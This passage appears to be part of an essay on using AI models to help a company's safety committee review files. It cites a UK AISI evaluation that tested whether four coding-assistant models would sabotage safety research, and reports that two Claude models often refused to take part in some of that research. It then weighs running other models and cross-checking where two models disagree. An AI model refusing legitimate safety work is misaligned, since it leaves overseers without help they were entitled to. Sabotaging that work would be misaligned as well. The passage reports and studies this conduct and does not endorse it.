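Such behaviour may be rare in ordinary use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for the British government whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the research. An AI reader that refused to open files about dangerous abilities would be of little use to a safety committee, and the staff would need to notice each refusal and read the file themselves.

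Using another developer's model would avoid the most direct conflict of interest, but it would send the company's secrets to a competitor. The staff could instead run an openly available model on a computer that only they control. It would probably be weaker than the company's best model, but that matters less for comparing dates and wording than for judging a virology test. They could also run the company's model on the same files and read any record on which the two models disagreed.
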